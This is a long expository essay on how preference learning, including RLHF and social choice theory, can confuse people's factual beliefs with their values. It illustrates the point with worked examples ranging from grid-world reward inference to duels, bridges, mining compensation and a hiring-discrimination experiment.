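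The derivation assumed that the learner knows V. A learner that doesn't know V can pick any reward from the family of rewards that Cao and colleagues described, and the error may then spread over many states. But every reward in the family reproduces the observed choices in the world the learner assumes, so the assistant would still tend to leave the water raw.

### Three ways to score a comparison

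Developers of language models usually infer rewards from comparisons between pairs of outputs, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. For tasks that unfold over time, the rater compares two *partial trajectories*, short stretches of states and actions. The developer assumes that the rater gives each stretch a score and usually picks the higher one. Marklund and Van Roy compare three candidates for that score:

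- *Partial return* adds up the rewards of the steps shown.
- *Cumulative advantage* adds up, for each step, how far the action falls short of the best one available in that state.
- *Bootstrapped return* adds up the rewards of the steps shown, then adds V for the state where the stretch ends, which is the rater's own estimate of what will follow.

Their example of a person who thinks a grid wraps around shows how the scores differ. To put numbers on it, suppose a row has seven cells, with a treasure worth 10 in the last one and a penalty of 1 for each step. The robot starts in the second cell. One clip shows it moving one step left, to the end, and the other shows it moving two steps right. Someone who knows the left end is a dead end sees that the treasure is six steps away after the first clip and three after the second. Someone who believes the row wraps around thinks the treasure is one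 step away after the first clip.

| Score | Left clip, dead end | Right clip, dead end | Left clip, wraps around | Right clip, wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

A rater who went by partial return would choose the left clip under either belief, because it is shorter. It is hard to believe that people judge clips this way. Christiano and colleagues popularised partial return in 2017 and used it to fit rewards. Marklund and Van Roy also point out that the fitted rewards reflected those that raters anticipated as well as those on the screen.

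Under both of the other two scores, the rater's choice depends on the rater's belief. In this example the predicted choice is even the same, since the scores differ only by the value of the starting cell. But a learner needs to know different things to infer rewards from choices under each score. To turn advantages into rewards, the learner must apply a model of the world, and applying the true model to a rater who believes in wrapping produces the spurious reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy show that the best policy under such a reward is the one that would be best if the rater's beliefs were true, as in the example of the assistant and the river water.

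### Fitting expectations along with rewards

Marklund and Van Roy fix this by assuming bootstrapped return and letting the data determine both r and V. The learner starts with arbitrary numbers for each, predicts the rater's choices from them, and adjusts both until the predictions match. It does not check whether V is accurate or how the rater arrived at it. If a rater believes in wrapping, the learner puts the high value of the left end in V, leaving only the treasure and the step penalty in r.

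The data can separate the reward r from the value V because r counts at every step of a clip, while V counts only for the state where the clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels, and the choice between them depends only on rewards.

The theory behind this rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the rater's preferences over complete, never-ending futures, including gambles between them. The second is that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future that starts with that clip and continues as they believe it will. These beliefs consist of a policy and a set of transition probabilities, and they may be wrong.

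Marklund and Van Roy prove from these axioms that some pair (r, V) accounts for all the rater's preferences between clips, and that in any such pair, r correctly ranks the complete futures. Beliefs can still affect the recovered reward, because the proof constructs a reward measured relative to the long-run average the rater expects. Two raters with different beliefs may therefore get different rewards, but the difference is the same in every state, so it doesn't change which future is better.

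The constant depends on a condition in the second axiom, that the rater believes what happens in a clip has no permanent effect on how often each state occurs later. This is reasonable for a robot on a grid, but it fails for a community that thinks an act brings a lasting curse or eternal salvation, or causes a species to vanish. The long-run average would then depend on where the clip ends, and the proof would no longer apply. Marklund and Van Roy themselves name a second strong assumption, that the rater's rewards depend only on states the learner observes. The Gujarati case would violate this assumption if the learner had no state for an angry goddess.

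The test used two simulated people who both wanted a robot in the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side, and so valued every corner highly. Each person compared pairs of short random clips, and the learner fitted each person's choices separately. It recovered the shared reward from both sets of choices. Roughly 15,000 comparisons brought the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

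That is a lot of comparisons to estimate 25 rewards and 25 values, although the researchers had made the problem harder by removing every pair of clips that ended in the same cell. Learning slowed considerably when they multiplied V by 2, 4 or 8, because expectations then outweighed the rewards. Showing only pairs that ended in the same cell sped up learning again, and helped most when V was largest.

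The simulated people chose by bootstrapped return, as the learner assumed. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens with unlimited data when that assumption is wrong. The table shows whether each learner's final reward matches the person's goals.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
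| By partial return | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage, with accurate beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

The third row matters most for groups that disagree about facts. If people judge each step against the one they wrongly believe is best, the repair fails along with the other methods, and the robot pushes against the left-hand wall. Researchers could test which score people use by showing them clips with different starting points. A rater who goes by advantage would prefer a good chess move in a lost position to a careless one in a won position, while a rater who goes by bootstrapped return would probably prefer the reverse. Marklund and Van Roy support their choice with axioms and simulations, not data from human raters.

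For the bottom left entry in the table, suppose one action has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of 0.5, but clips containing the first tend to end in promising states and clips containing the second tend to end in bad ones. If such pairs are common enough in the data, a learner that assumes partial return will rank the first action higher, even when the rater's expectations are accurate. The learner could therefore infer different rewards for two groups with the same values and beliefs because they rated different clips.

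### What a comparison of groups would need

To use the repair on two communities, a researcher would fit a separate r and V for each and compare only the r's. Both communities would have to compare clips that share end points, or at least clips that reach the same states by many different routes. The researcher would also have to allow for differences in how consistently the groups answer, because in the usual model inconsistent answers look like weak preferences and shrink every estimated reward. Marklund and Van Roy rescaled each learned reward to the same range before measuring its error, but doing this for communities would discard any difference in how strongly they care overall.

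The simulation tests part of this procedure, since the learner inferred the same reward from choices based on different beliefs. The simulation did not include two people who differed in both beliefs and rewards, which a comparison of communities has to handle.

Preference data for language models are even less suitable. A rater usually compares two complete replies to the same prompt. If a reply's score is its own reward plus the value of what the rater expects to follow, and each reply leads to a different future, then the data reflect only the sum. A community that doubts a vaccine works and one that cares little about the disease will both mark down a reply that recommends it. (This follows from the scoring rule, but Marklund and Van Roy studied grids, not language models.) To separate the two terms, raters would have to judge outcomes as well as advice. For example, the villagers could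 compare two accounts of a week that ends with everyone well, one in which the household boils its water and one in which it doesn't.

### Clusters of raters

A single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons tends to follow the majority. To keep a large group from outweighing a small one, some methods sort raters into clusters and fit a separate reward or language model to each. The clusters are given names such as preference types, value groups or value systems. But they are based on similar answers, which can come from shared factual beliefs as well as shared values.

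*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into learning a *grounding* and learning *value systems*. The grounding, which the whole society shares, scores every action in every state on each of several named values, such as safety and comfort. A value system is a set of weights on those values, and each cluster of members has its own. Every simulated member compares pairs of trajectories, answering which one serves a given value better and which one the member prefers overall. The algorithm alternates between moving members to the cluster that best predicts their answers and adjusting the scores and weights.

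The tests of the method used two artificial societies. In one, 15 simulated firefighters weighed professionalism against reaching victims no matter what. In the other, 28 simulated drivers weighed achievement, safety and comfort. On comparisons held back from training, the learned value systems matched the firefighters' preferences 97% of the time and the drivers' 91%, compared with 92% and 89% for an existing algorithm. The method found four or five clusters among the firefighters, who had five sets of weights, and four to six among the drivers, who had 14 sets.

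These figures show that the method can recover differences in weights when only the weights differ. The simulated members had no beliefs about the consequences of their actions, and the algorithm scores trajectories by partial return, which has no term for such beliefs. In a real society, people who weigh safety equally may disagree about what is safe. Suppose a shortcut scores +1 on achievement and −2 on safety in the shared grounding, and a group puts 0.6 of its weight on achievement and 0.4 on safety. By the shared scores, the group should refuse the shortcut (0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2). If it thinks the danger is much smaller and scores safety at −0.5, it accepts (0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4). A learner that uses −2 can fit this choice only by assigning the group a safety weight below one third.

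Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues justify the shared grounding by a near-consensus on what values mean, and give medicine as an example. But people can agree on what safety means and still disagree about which road is safer. Their design collects evidence of such disagreement, because in the first kind of question people are asked directly which trajectory is safer. If the members of one cluster consistently answered differently from everyone else, a researcher could suspect a factual disagreement and investigate before trusting the weights. The paper proposes groundings for individual agents as future work, and these could represent such differences.

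Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, use real datasets, including safety ratings of chatbot conversations and judgements about duties and rights. They form value groups by clustering the written reasons that accompany the labels, by assigning labels to ten universal values from a psychological taxonomy, or by sorting raters by age, ethnicity and similar traits. Their model learns an adjustment for each group, and training adds a penalty when the model's average prediction for a group differs from that group's actual labels.

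This improves *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On the judgements about duties, a model trained only on majority labels had a calibration slope of 0.56 within groups, where 1 is ideal, and the new model had a slope of 1.00. Ranking accuracy (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.69 for the majority-label model and 0.78 for the new one. On the chatbot conversations, it rose from 0.66 to 0.76, and the new model also matched minority labels better.

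Parappan and Henao take these results to support the hypothesis that disagreement in such tasks often comes from different values. The results show that knowing a rater's group helps predict their labels. But the analysis includes no measure of what raters believed about the facts, and a group defined by a shared belief would give the same pattern. If raters from the second village called the advice "river water is fine to drink" safe nine times in ten, a model that predicted 90% for them would be perfectly calibrated, whether the group was described by its values or its beliefs.

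The written reasons are sometimes better evidence, but clustering them by similar wording can mix factual claims with moral ones. A language model sorted the labels under the ten universal values, and psychologists who checked a sample agreed with 95% of its assignments. They were checking whether a label belonged under a given value, so their agreement could not show that holding the value had caused the rater to choose the label. Parappan and Henao acknowledge that demographic groups are only proxies for values and that reasons can be biased or inconsistent.

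### What a split vote can show

The form of the question also limits what clustering can find. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that if each rater answers only one question with two options, even infinitely many raters do not reveal the mix of preference types. Their proof uses a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. The votes on every question then split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent between the options.

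Asking people to choose among three replies instead of two can distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. Suppose three replies differ only in formality. Half the group likes formality and rates them 2, 0 and −2, while the other half dislikes it and rates them −2, 0 and 2. Under the softmax rule, each extreme reply gets about 44% of the combined vote and the middle one gets 12%. If nobody cared about formality, each would get a third. Chidambaram and colleagues use an econometric theorem to show that three-way choices identify the mix of types in general, provided that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the features vary enough, and which replies people see is unrelated to their type.

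One test used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. With three-way choices, the accuracy of the best model for each of the opposites rose from 52% and 55% to 58%, while accuracy for the third personality fell slightly. The researchers also simulated raters from polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. In one poll, 84% of Mexican respondents supported using the army against drug traffickers. A person's answer to that question must depend partly on whether they expect the army to succeed. The method identifies types of people who favour the same policies, so it would put someone who wants less violence and trusts the army in the same type as someone who simply likes seeing it deployed.

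Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what can be learned from votes before fitting a model of tastes. They define three quantities for a single question. The first is the average direction of preference, from −1 to 1. The second is *persistent disagreement*, the variance between people in their average leaning, which excludes wavering by any one person. The third is the share of responses that would have been a tie, a refusal or no opinion if the form had allowed those answers. They prove that anonymous votes between two options determine only the first of these quantities.

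An even split could come from people who all answer at random, from two firm camps of equal size, or from people who have no opinion but must tick a box. Collecting more votes would not distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same split.

Better questions would separate these quantities. An option to abstain reveals the third. Asking the same person twice reveals the second, since people in firm camps repeat their answers, unlike people who answer at random. Saravanan and colleagues show that persistent disagreement equals twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. If two raters disagree 50% of the time and a rater contradicts their own earlier answer 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is 0.8 out of a possible 1. In tests on synthetic data, a program given only anonymous votes did little better than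 chance at telling three such situations apart, while one also given repeated answers and abstentions identified all three reliably.

But a settled belief is as persistent as a settled value, so the second village will give the same answer about river water next week. Saravanan and colleagues say that persistent disagreement may reflect lasting differences in values or stable "nuisance factors", such as different readings of the task, and that their theorems can't distinguish the two. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that disagreement in real preference data often came from underspecified tasks, differences over the style of a reply, or refusals. Those causes are neither moral values nor beliefs about the world, so a stable split is weak evidence for either.

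Whether people disagree about facts or values affects what a system should do next. Saravanan and colleagues analyse a simple rule that averages the answers if the disagreement is mostly noise, asks for more input if many people abstain, and personalises if the disagreement persists. Personalising would suit the two villages if they differed in how much they minded the work of boiling water. Since they differ only about the risk, personalising would mean telling the second village that the river is safe to drink.

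## How can real differences in values be missed or read as ignorance?

A preference learner can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a difference in values. This happens when two groups make the same choice for opposite reasons, or when they choose differently and the learner assumes that one of them has the facts wrong. Economists have studied the first case closely because they usually treat unanimous agreement as the safest guide to what is good for everyone.

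### A duel that both men want

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back down. Each man gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, so they rank the three outcomes in opposite orders. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win.

A man who expects to win with probability p gets an expected utility of

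p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

from fighting. This is positive when p is above five sixths, or about 83%. At 85% it is 0.1, so both men fight. No single belief about the winner could lead both of them to do so, because their chances of winning add up to 1. The two utilities also add up to −4 whoever wins.

This is *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree on a choice because their differences in beliefs and values cancel out. A learner that gave each man an even chance of winning would infer that both would enjoy winning more than they would mind losing. It would attribute the same taste for duelling to two men who want opposite outcomes.

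### Agreement without shared reasons

The *Pareto principle* holds that if every member of a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) introduced the phrase "spurious unanimity" while attacking this principle. Its example is a poor country where everyone supports building a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and people. Everyone else wants to keep the old way of life and expects only a little extra traffic.

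Mongin argues that an observer who ranks options for a society needs reasons for the ranking. The fact that people prefer something isn't itself a reason, because they may be expressing a taste or may have overlooked a consequence. The observer therefore has to rely on the people's own reasons, and here those reasons conflict. Choosing between them requires a principle beyond the Pareto principle. Mongin concludes only that the agreement is no argument for the bridge, without claiming that the bridge is a bad idea.

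Someone who thinks a community is entitled to whatever its members unanimously decide will not be persuaded. Mongin treats that view as a separate principle about who has the authority to decide. Whether or not anyone should build the bridge, the vote doesn't show that the two groups want the same thing, so the dispute matters little for inferring values.

Such cases are not rare in theory. Mongin shows that in Savage's model, if two people assign different probabilities and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree spuriously about infinitely many pairs of options.

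Groups with different values can back the same project even when they agree on all the facts. In a variant of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The group Mongin calls the cynics wants the traditional way of life to end and dislikes the benefit to the poor, while the sentimentalists want the poor to benefit and regret the loss of the traditional way of life. Both groups back the bridge if each cares more about the effect it likes. An observer could not detect the difference from the vote on the bridge, but could expose it by offering a project that had only one of the two effects.

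### Combining the preferences of people who disagree about facts

Economists leaned on unanimity partly because of a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that everyone, including a planner who ranks options for society, maximises expected utility and accepts the same probabilities. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. Then the planner's utility function must have the form

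u₀ = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ + a constant,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' utility functions and the α's are weights. Harsanyi took this as a strong argument for utilitarianism.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) proved that the result fails when people's beliefs differ. A simple example, not from the paper, shows the difficulty. Suppose each duellist has a favourite wine that the other cares nothing about. The planner compares two offers to the first man: a bottle if he wins the duel, or a bottle if a wheel with a known 80% chance stops on red. He prefers to bet on himself and his opponent is indifferent, so a planner who respects unanimity must rank that bet at least as high as the wheel. If the planner cares at all about the first man's wine, the planner must therefore put his chance of winning at 80% or more. The same offers to the second man would require putting his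 chance at 80% or more too. They can't both be that likely to win, so a planner with only one set of probabilities has to disregard one man's wishes.

Mongin's theorem covers the general case, under some technical conditions. A planner who only has to follow strict preferences that everyone shares must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If the planner must also side with those who have a preference when everyone else is indifferent, no consistent ranking exists.

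### Which agreements should count?

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by restricting the Pareto principle. They call an option a *lottery* if all individuals assign the same probabilities to its possible outcomes. Under their condition, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds if and only if society's utility function is a linear combination of individual utility functions, and society's probabilities are a linear combination of individual probabilities with weights that sum to 1. Ensuring that all the weights are positive requires further conditions. The duel is not a lottery, because the men assign different probabilities to its outcomes, so the condition does not require society to follow their agreement.

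A weaker restriction comes from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They say that option f dominates option g if it meets two requirements:

- Everyone involved strictly prefers f to g, given their actual beliefs. A person is involved if there is at least one state in which they are not indifferent between the two.
- Some single probability distribution exists under which f has a higher expected utility than g for every person involved.

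Nobody has to hold that shared belief. In one of their examples, Ann thinks the price of oil will probably exceed 100 dollars a barrel a year from now, Bill thinks it probably won't, and they bet on it. No single belief could make both of them want the bet. In another, Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks it has only a 30% chance but is willing to invest a million dollars for half the profit. Either belief would justify the deal for both, so the deal passes.

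| Agreement | Do their beliefs about the outcome coincide? | Could one belief justify everyone's choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The duel | No | No |
| Ann and Bill's bet on oil | No | No |
| Agnes and Barry's start-up | No | Yes |
| Communities A and C accept a vaccine at a cost of 2 | No | Yes, any probability of an outbreak above 0.2 |

The last row shows that these tests give only limited evidence about values. The vaccination passes the second test even though C values protection five times as much as A does. That test is for deciding whether to endorse an agreement, and an agreement can deserve endorsement while hiding a large difference in what people care about.

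### Equal probabilities, different information

People who share a belief may have reached it from different evidence. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato called the resulting problem *complementary ignorance*. Suppose an outbreak has a 49% chance of coming from the river, a 49% chance of coming from the market and a 2% chance of coming from a rare fungus. Two villages must choose between a medicine that works on anything from the river or the market and one that works only on the fungus. A test in the first village has ruled out the river, and a test in the second has ruled out the market. Neither village knows the other's result.

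Each village now gives the fungus a probability of 0.02 ÷ 0.51, or about 4%, and prefers the common medicine. They agree that this medicine has a 96% chance of working, so the restricted condition applies. A planner who averages their beliefs also gets 4%, whatever the weights. But the two tests together rule out everything except the fungus, so the medicine they unanimously chose will do nothing.

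*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) replies that the problem disappears if people can exchange their information and have a common interest in doing so. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, instead counts unanimity only when people agree on the probability of every event, even events irrelevant to the choice. The villages disagree about the river and the market, so their agreement about the medicine no longer counts. Dietrich's method also multiplies probabilities, whereas Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's adds them. Each village gives one of the two common sources zero probability, so both products are zero and the fungus gets all the probability.

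*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) allows for people who cannot settle on one probability. In its example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think that the probability of state A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A reform would give Ann a utility of 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and would give Bob the reverse. The status quo gives each of them 0. Neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would gain 10 on average if the probability were 0.8, and Bob would gain 10 on average if it were 0.2. Yet the reform lowers their combined utility by 40 in either state. Their beliefs are identical, but each relies on a different part of the range to reach the same judgement. Spurious unanimity can therefore occur even when a survey finds no difference in beliefs.

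The full Pareto principle can still fail when beliefs are imprecise. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. If each person cares about something that leaves the rest indifferent, a planner who follows the principle must ignore someone unless there is a probability distribution that everyone considers most plausible. This holds even if their beliefs differ only slightly.

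### Applying the repairs with choices alone

To use the restricted Pareto condition, a planner has to know which events people assign the same probability. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out that a planner who knew this much about people's beliefs would already know enough to pool their private information.

An observer who knows people's utilities can apply the no-betting test without knowing their beliefs, which Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler present as an advantage. They have in mind cases such as pension funds, where a regulator could fix the utility function in advance. A preference learner can't rely on this advantage, because it has to infer utilities from people's choices, and to do that it needs to know their beliefs.

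In the duel, for example, suppose a learner assumes that both men think the fight is even, and gives each a utility of 1 for winning and −0.5 for losing. Fighting is then worth 0.25 to both, which fits their choice. The duel passes both tests under these assumptions, because the men's beliefs coincide and one belief justifies both decisions, but it fails both with their true beliefs and utilities. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* explicitly requires the beliefs and utilities in the model to be the person's actual rationale for the preference, not merely to fit the choices.

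Pivato and Tchouante's theorem suggests a partial solution. People who disagree about next year's rainfall will still nearly agree on the chance that the measurement's fifth decimal digit is even. The theorem uses sequences of such events, to which even people with very different beliefs assign closer and closer probabilities. It derives a weighted sum of utilities from them without a rule for combining beliefs. An observer could offer gambles on such events to compare values without first measuring beliefs. But ordinary records of behaviour contain few choices of this kind, and the observer would have to assume that people's beliefs are smooth enough for the method to work.

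### When dissent looks like ignorance

The second form of the error arises when groups disagree. In an earlier draft of the duel paper, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) remark that in questions of social welfare only probabilities can be correct or incorrect. If so, treating a disagreement as factual implies that somebody is wrong. A learner that assumes shared values and fits a belief to each group will treat every disagreement as factual.

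Suppose a mining company wants to dig near two towns, Ashby and Birley, each of which has a lake. Both towns know that the mine has a 0.1 chance of poisoning the lake. Ashby values its lake at 20 and Birley, where people fish and bury their dead beside the water, values its lake at 60. The least compensation that each will accept is the probability times the value, so Ashby asks for 2 and Birley for 6. A learner that assumes a value for the lake and solves for the belief gets

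inferred p = true p × true value ÷ assumed value.

| Town | Believed probability | Value of lake | Compensation asked | Inferred p if the lake is worth 20 to everyone | Inferred p if it is worth 60 to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Birley | 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the learner assumes both towns have Ashby's values, it concludes that Birley exaggerates the danger threefold, whereas if it assumes they have Birley's, it concludes that Ashby underestimates the danger. Neither town is mistaken, but the learner sees ignorance in whichever town's values differ from the ones it assumed.

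An assistant that accepted the first diagnosis might "correct" Birley's belief to 0.1 and settle for 2 on its behalf, leaving the town worse off by 4. If the company sent a leaflet explaining the true risk, Birley would believe it and still ask for 6. The learner could explain this too, by supposing that people had not believed the leaflet.

Its account would fail only if a town asked for more than 20, because the inferred probability would then exceed 1. Even then, a learner that can attribute further beliefs to the town could suppose that the town expected the poison to spread to its wells. Assuming shared values does little harm where people plausibly want the same thing, as in the study of tennis players, who presumably all wanted to win.

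### The information deficit model

People make this inference about each other. In science communication research, the *information deficit model* is the assumption that the public resists a technology or a scientific conclusion mainly because it lacks knowledge, so better teaching would win it over. A campaigner who holds this view, like the learner in the mining example, takes the values for granted and attributes dissent to a lack of knowledge.

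Some evidence supports the view that people's attitudes depend on what they know. In *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (2008), Allum, Sturgis and colleagues analysed 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science. This small relationship varied more between fields of science than between cultures. Specific knowledge can matter more than general knowledge. In *Knowledge as a Driver of Public Perceptions about Climate Change Reassessed* (2016), Shi, Visschers and colleagues reported from six countries that people who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, but knowing more about its physical side was not linked to greater concern.

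In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed about 1,500 American adults. The divide over climate change was widest among those who understood science and numbers best, though it should have narrowed among them if ignorance explained it. As their scores rose, people with egalitarian and communal outlooks saw more risk, and people with hierarchical and individualist outlooks saw less. This counts against a simple lack of knowledge as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the two sides differ only in values, because the survey asked how serious the risk was, which is partly a factual question. The survey also tested general ability more than knowledge of the climate.

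Dissenters who seem ignorant may know something that the experts don't. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British officials told sheep farmers in Cumbria that restrictions on selling their animals would last only weeks. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they distrusted this advice and that scientists had neglected the farmers' knowledge of their land. The predictions relied on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, but in the peaty soil of the hills it stayed available to plants for years.

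Opposition to genetically modified food shows how ignorance and a difference in values can occur together. *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) found that the strongest opponents scored lowest on tests of science and genetics, much as the deficit model would predict. But Scott, Inbar and Rozin, in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States* (2016), asked opponents whether such food should be banned no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks, and about seven in ten said yes. Some may not have meant it literally, but those who did would have no reason to change their minds if they learned that the risks were small.

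## What happens when beliefs are measured separately?

Scott, Inbar and Rozin tried to keep people's beliefs from affecting the answers to their question. Economists more often ask people what they expect and use the answers in place of an assumption. Manski recommends this because choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values, and researchers seldom have grounds for the expectations they assume people hold. Economists who take his advice can estimate the same people's values with both assumed and measured beliefs, and the two estimates sometimes point in opposite directions.

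### Four employers who make the same decisions

Economists usually trace discrimination to one of two sources. In *taste-based* discrimination, an employer dislikes dealing with members of a group. In *statistical* discrimination, the employer can't see how productive an applicant is and relies on the average for the applicant's group. The first comes from the employer's values and the second from the employer's beliefs, which economists have usually assumed are correct. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, work out what follows if the employer is wrong about the group.

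In their model, an employer sees each applicant's score on an imperfect test, combines it with what they believe about the applicant's group, and hires anyone whose expected productivity reaches a bar, u. An employer with a distaste for a group sets it a higher bar. If productivity and test errors both follow bell curves, the lowest score that gets an applicant hired is

cut-off = u + w(u − m).

Here m is the employer's belief about the group's average productivity. The weight w is larger if the employer thinks that members of the group are much alike or that the test reveals little about them.

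Suppose the employer sets group M a bar of 6, believes the group's average is 5, and has a w of 0.25. The cut-off for M is then 6.25. A researcher sees that the employer requires 6.75 from group F. At least four kinds of employer would set this higher cut-off for F.

| Bar for group F, u | Believed average of F, m | Weight, w | Cut-off for F | How the employer regards F differently from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
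| 6.4 | 5 | 0.25 | 6.75 | Dislikes hiring from F |
| 6.3 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 6.75 | Dislikes it slightly less, and thinks F a little less productive |
| 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 6.75 | Thinks F much less productive |
| 6 | 5 | 0.75 | 6.75 | Thinks the test a third as informative about F |

Bohren and colleagues call the set of such combinations an *isodiscrimination curve*, after consumer indifference curves in economics. With w fixed at 0.25, the curve is the straight line u = 5.4 + 0.2m, so the employer's bar can be 0.2 lower for every point by which they underrate the group. In a well-known kind of experiment, researchers send employers fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. However many CVs they send, they can at best discover which curve an employer is on, but not where on that curve the employer is.

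Researchers often try to find that place by looking at how the two groups actually perform. A study of lending, for example, may compare a bank's approval rates for two groups with their default rates. Suppose the true averages are 5 for M and 4.5 for F. A researcher who assumes the employer knows this will conclude that the bar for F is 6.3, which implies a mild distaste. But if the employer believes F's average is 3, the bar is 6 and there is no distaste. If the employer believes both groups average 5, the bar is 6.4 and the distaste is stronger than the researcher thinks. In both cases the researcher has counted a mistaken belief as part of the employer's values, as with the villagers and their river water.

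This *outcomes-based test* can still rule out that an employer has accurate beliefs and no distaste. Such an employer would have a cut-off of 6 + 0.25 × 1.5, or 6.375, for group F. A cut-off of 6.75 therefore shows that the employer dislikes the group or is wrong about it, but not which.

Few economists studying discrimination had checked whether the beliefs behind it were accurate. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination and appeared in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 65 discussed whether tastes or beliefs were responsible, and 49 ran a formal test. Only 11 mentioned that the beliefs might be inaccurate, and seven tested whether they were. Seven papers measured beliefs, but three of those did not compare them with the truth.

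### A hiring experiment

To find out how much the assumption matters, Bohren and colleagues recruited 589 people in the United States and India through an online marketplace to act as workers and gave them 50 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They then recruited another 577 people as employers, who each looked at 20 worker profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each person. The profiles gave age, gender and nationality, along with details such as a favourite film and a preference for tea or coffee, but no test scores.

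One of the 20 offers counted. A random number set the price, and the employer hired the worker only if the offer was above it. The employer then paid that price and received one cent for each question the worker had answered correctly. Because the offer didn't affect the price, employers had no reason to bid less than they thought a worker was worth.

Employers offered Indian workers an average of 32.85 cents and Americans 30.71. They offered men an average of 31.90 cents and women 30.85. After making their offers, employers guessed each group's average score. A correct answer was worth a cent, so a researcher can subtract the gap in scores from the gap in offers and treat the remainder as preference. In the table below, a positive gap favours the group named first.

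| Comparison | Gap in offers | Gap in real scores | Gap in believed scores | Preference inferred from real scores | Preference inferred from believed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans and Indians | −2.14 | +0.65 | −2.72 | 2.79 against Americans | 0.58 against Indians |
| Men and women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 | 2.27 against men | 0.84 against men |
| Younger and older | +0.54 | +0.37 | +1.84 | 0.17 for the younger | 1.30 against the younger |

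In Bohren and colleagues' study, Americans scored slightly higher than Indians, but the difference was not statistically significant. Employers expected Indians to do much better and made lower offers to Americans. A researcher who assumed that employers knew how the groups had scored would conclude that employers were prejudiced against Americans. Once employers' actual beliefs are taken into account, the inferred preference favors Americans, because those beliefs would justify an even larger gap in offers than the one observed.

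Measuring beliefs can also reveal a preference that behaviour alone would hide. Offers to younger and older workers differed by about as much as their scores did, so an outcomes-based test would suggest that employers had no preference about age itself. But employers believed that younger workers would do considerably better, and did not offer them correspondingly higher pay. Bohren and colleagues take this as a sign of some preference against younger workers.

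The small preferences in the last column are weaker evidence than the disappearance of the large one. All three go against the group that employers thought was better at mathematics. Employers with no preference between the groups would produce the same pattern if they were cautious and raised their offers by only part of the difference they expected. Bohren and colleagues add that employers who seem to favour women over men may have wanted to pay people equally, rather than disliked men.

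Some studies of discrimination compare the decisions of evaluators from different groups, such as officers of different races, and treat differences as evidence about tastes. This assumes that all evaluators hold the same beliefs, which the experiment also tested. The assumption held for men and women, who had the same beliefs about the gender gap in scores, but not for Indian and American employers. Their beliefs about nationality differed significantly, and the Indians thought more highly of the Americans.

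### What employers did with the right figures

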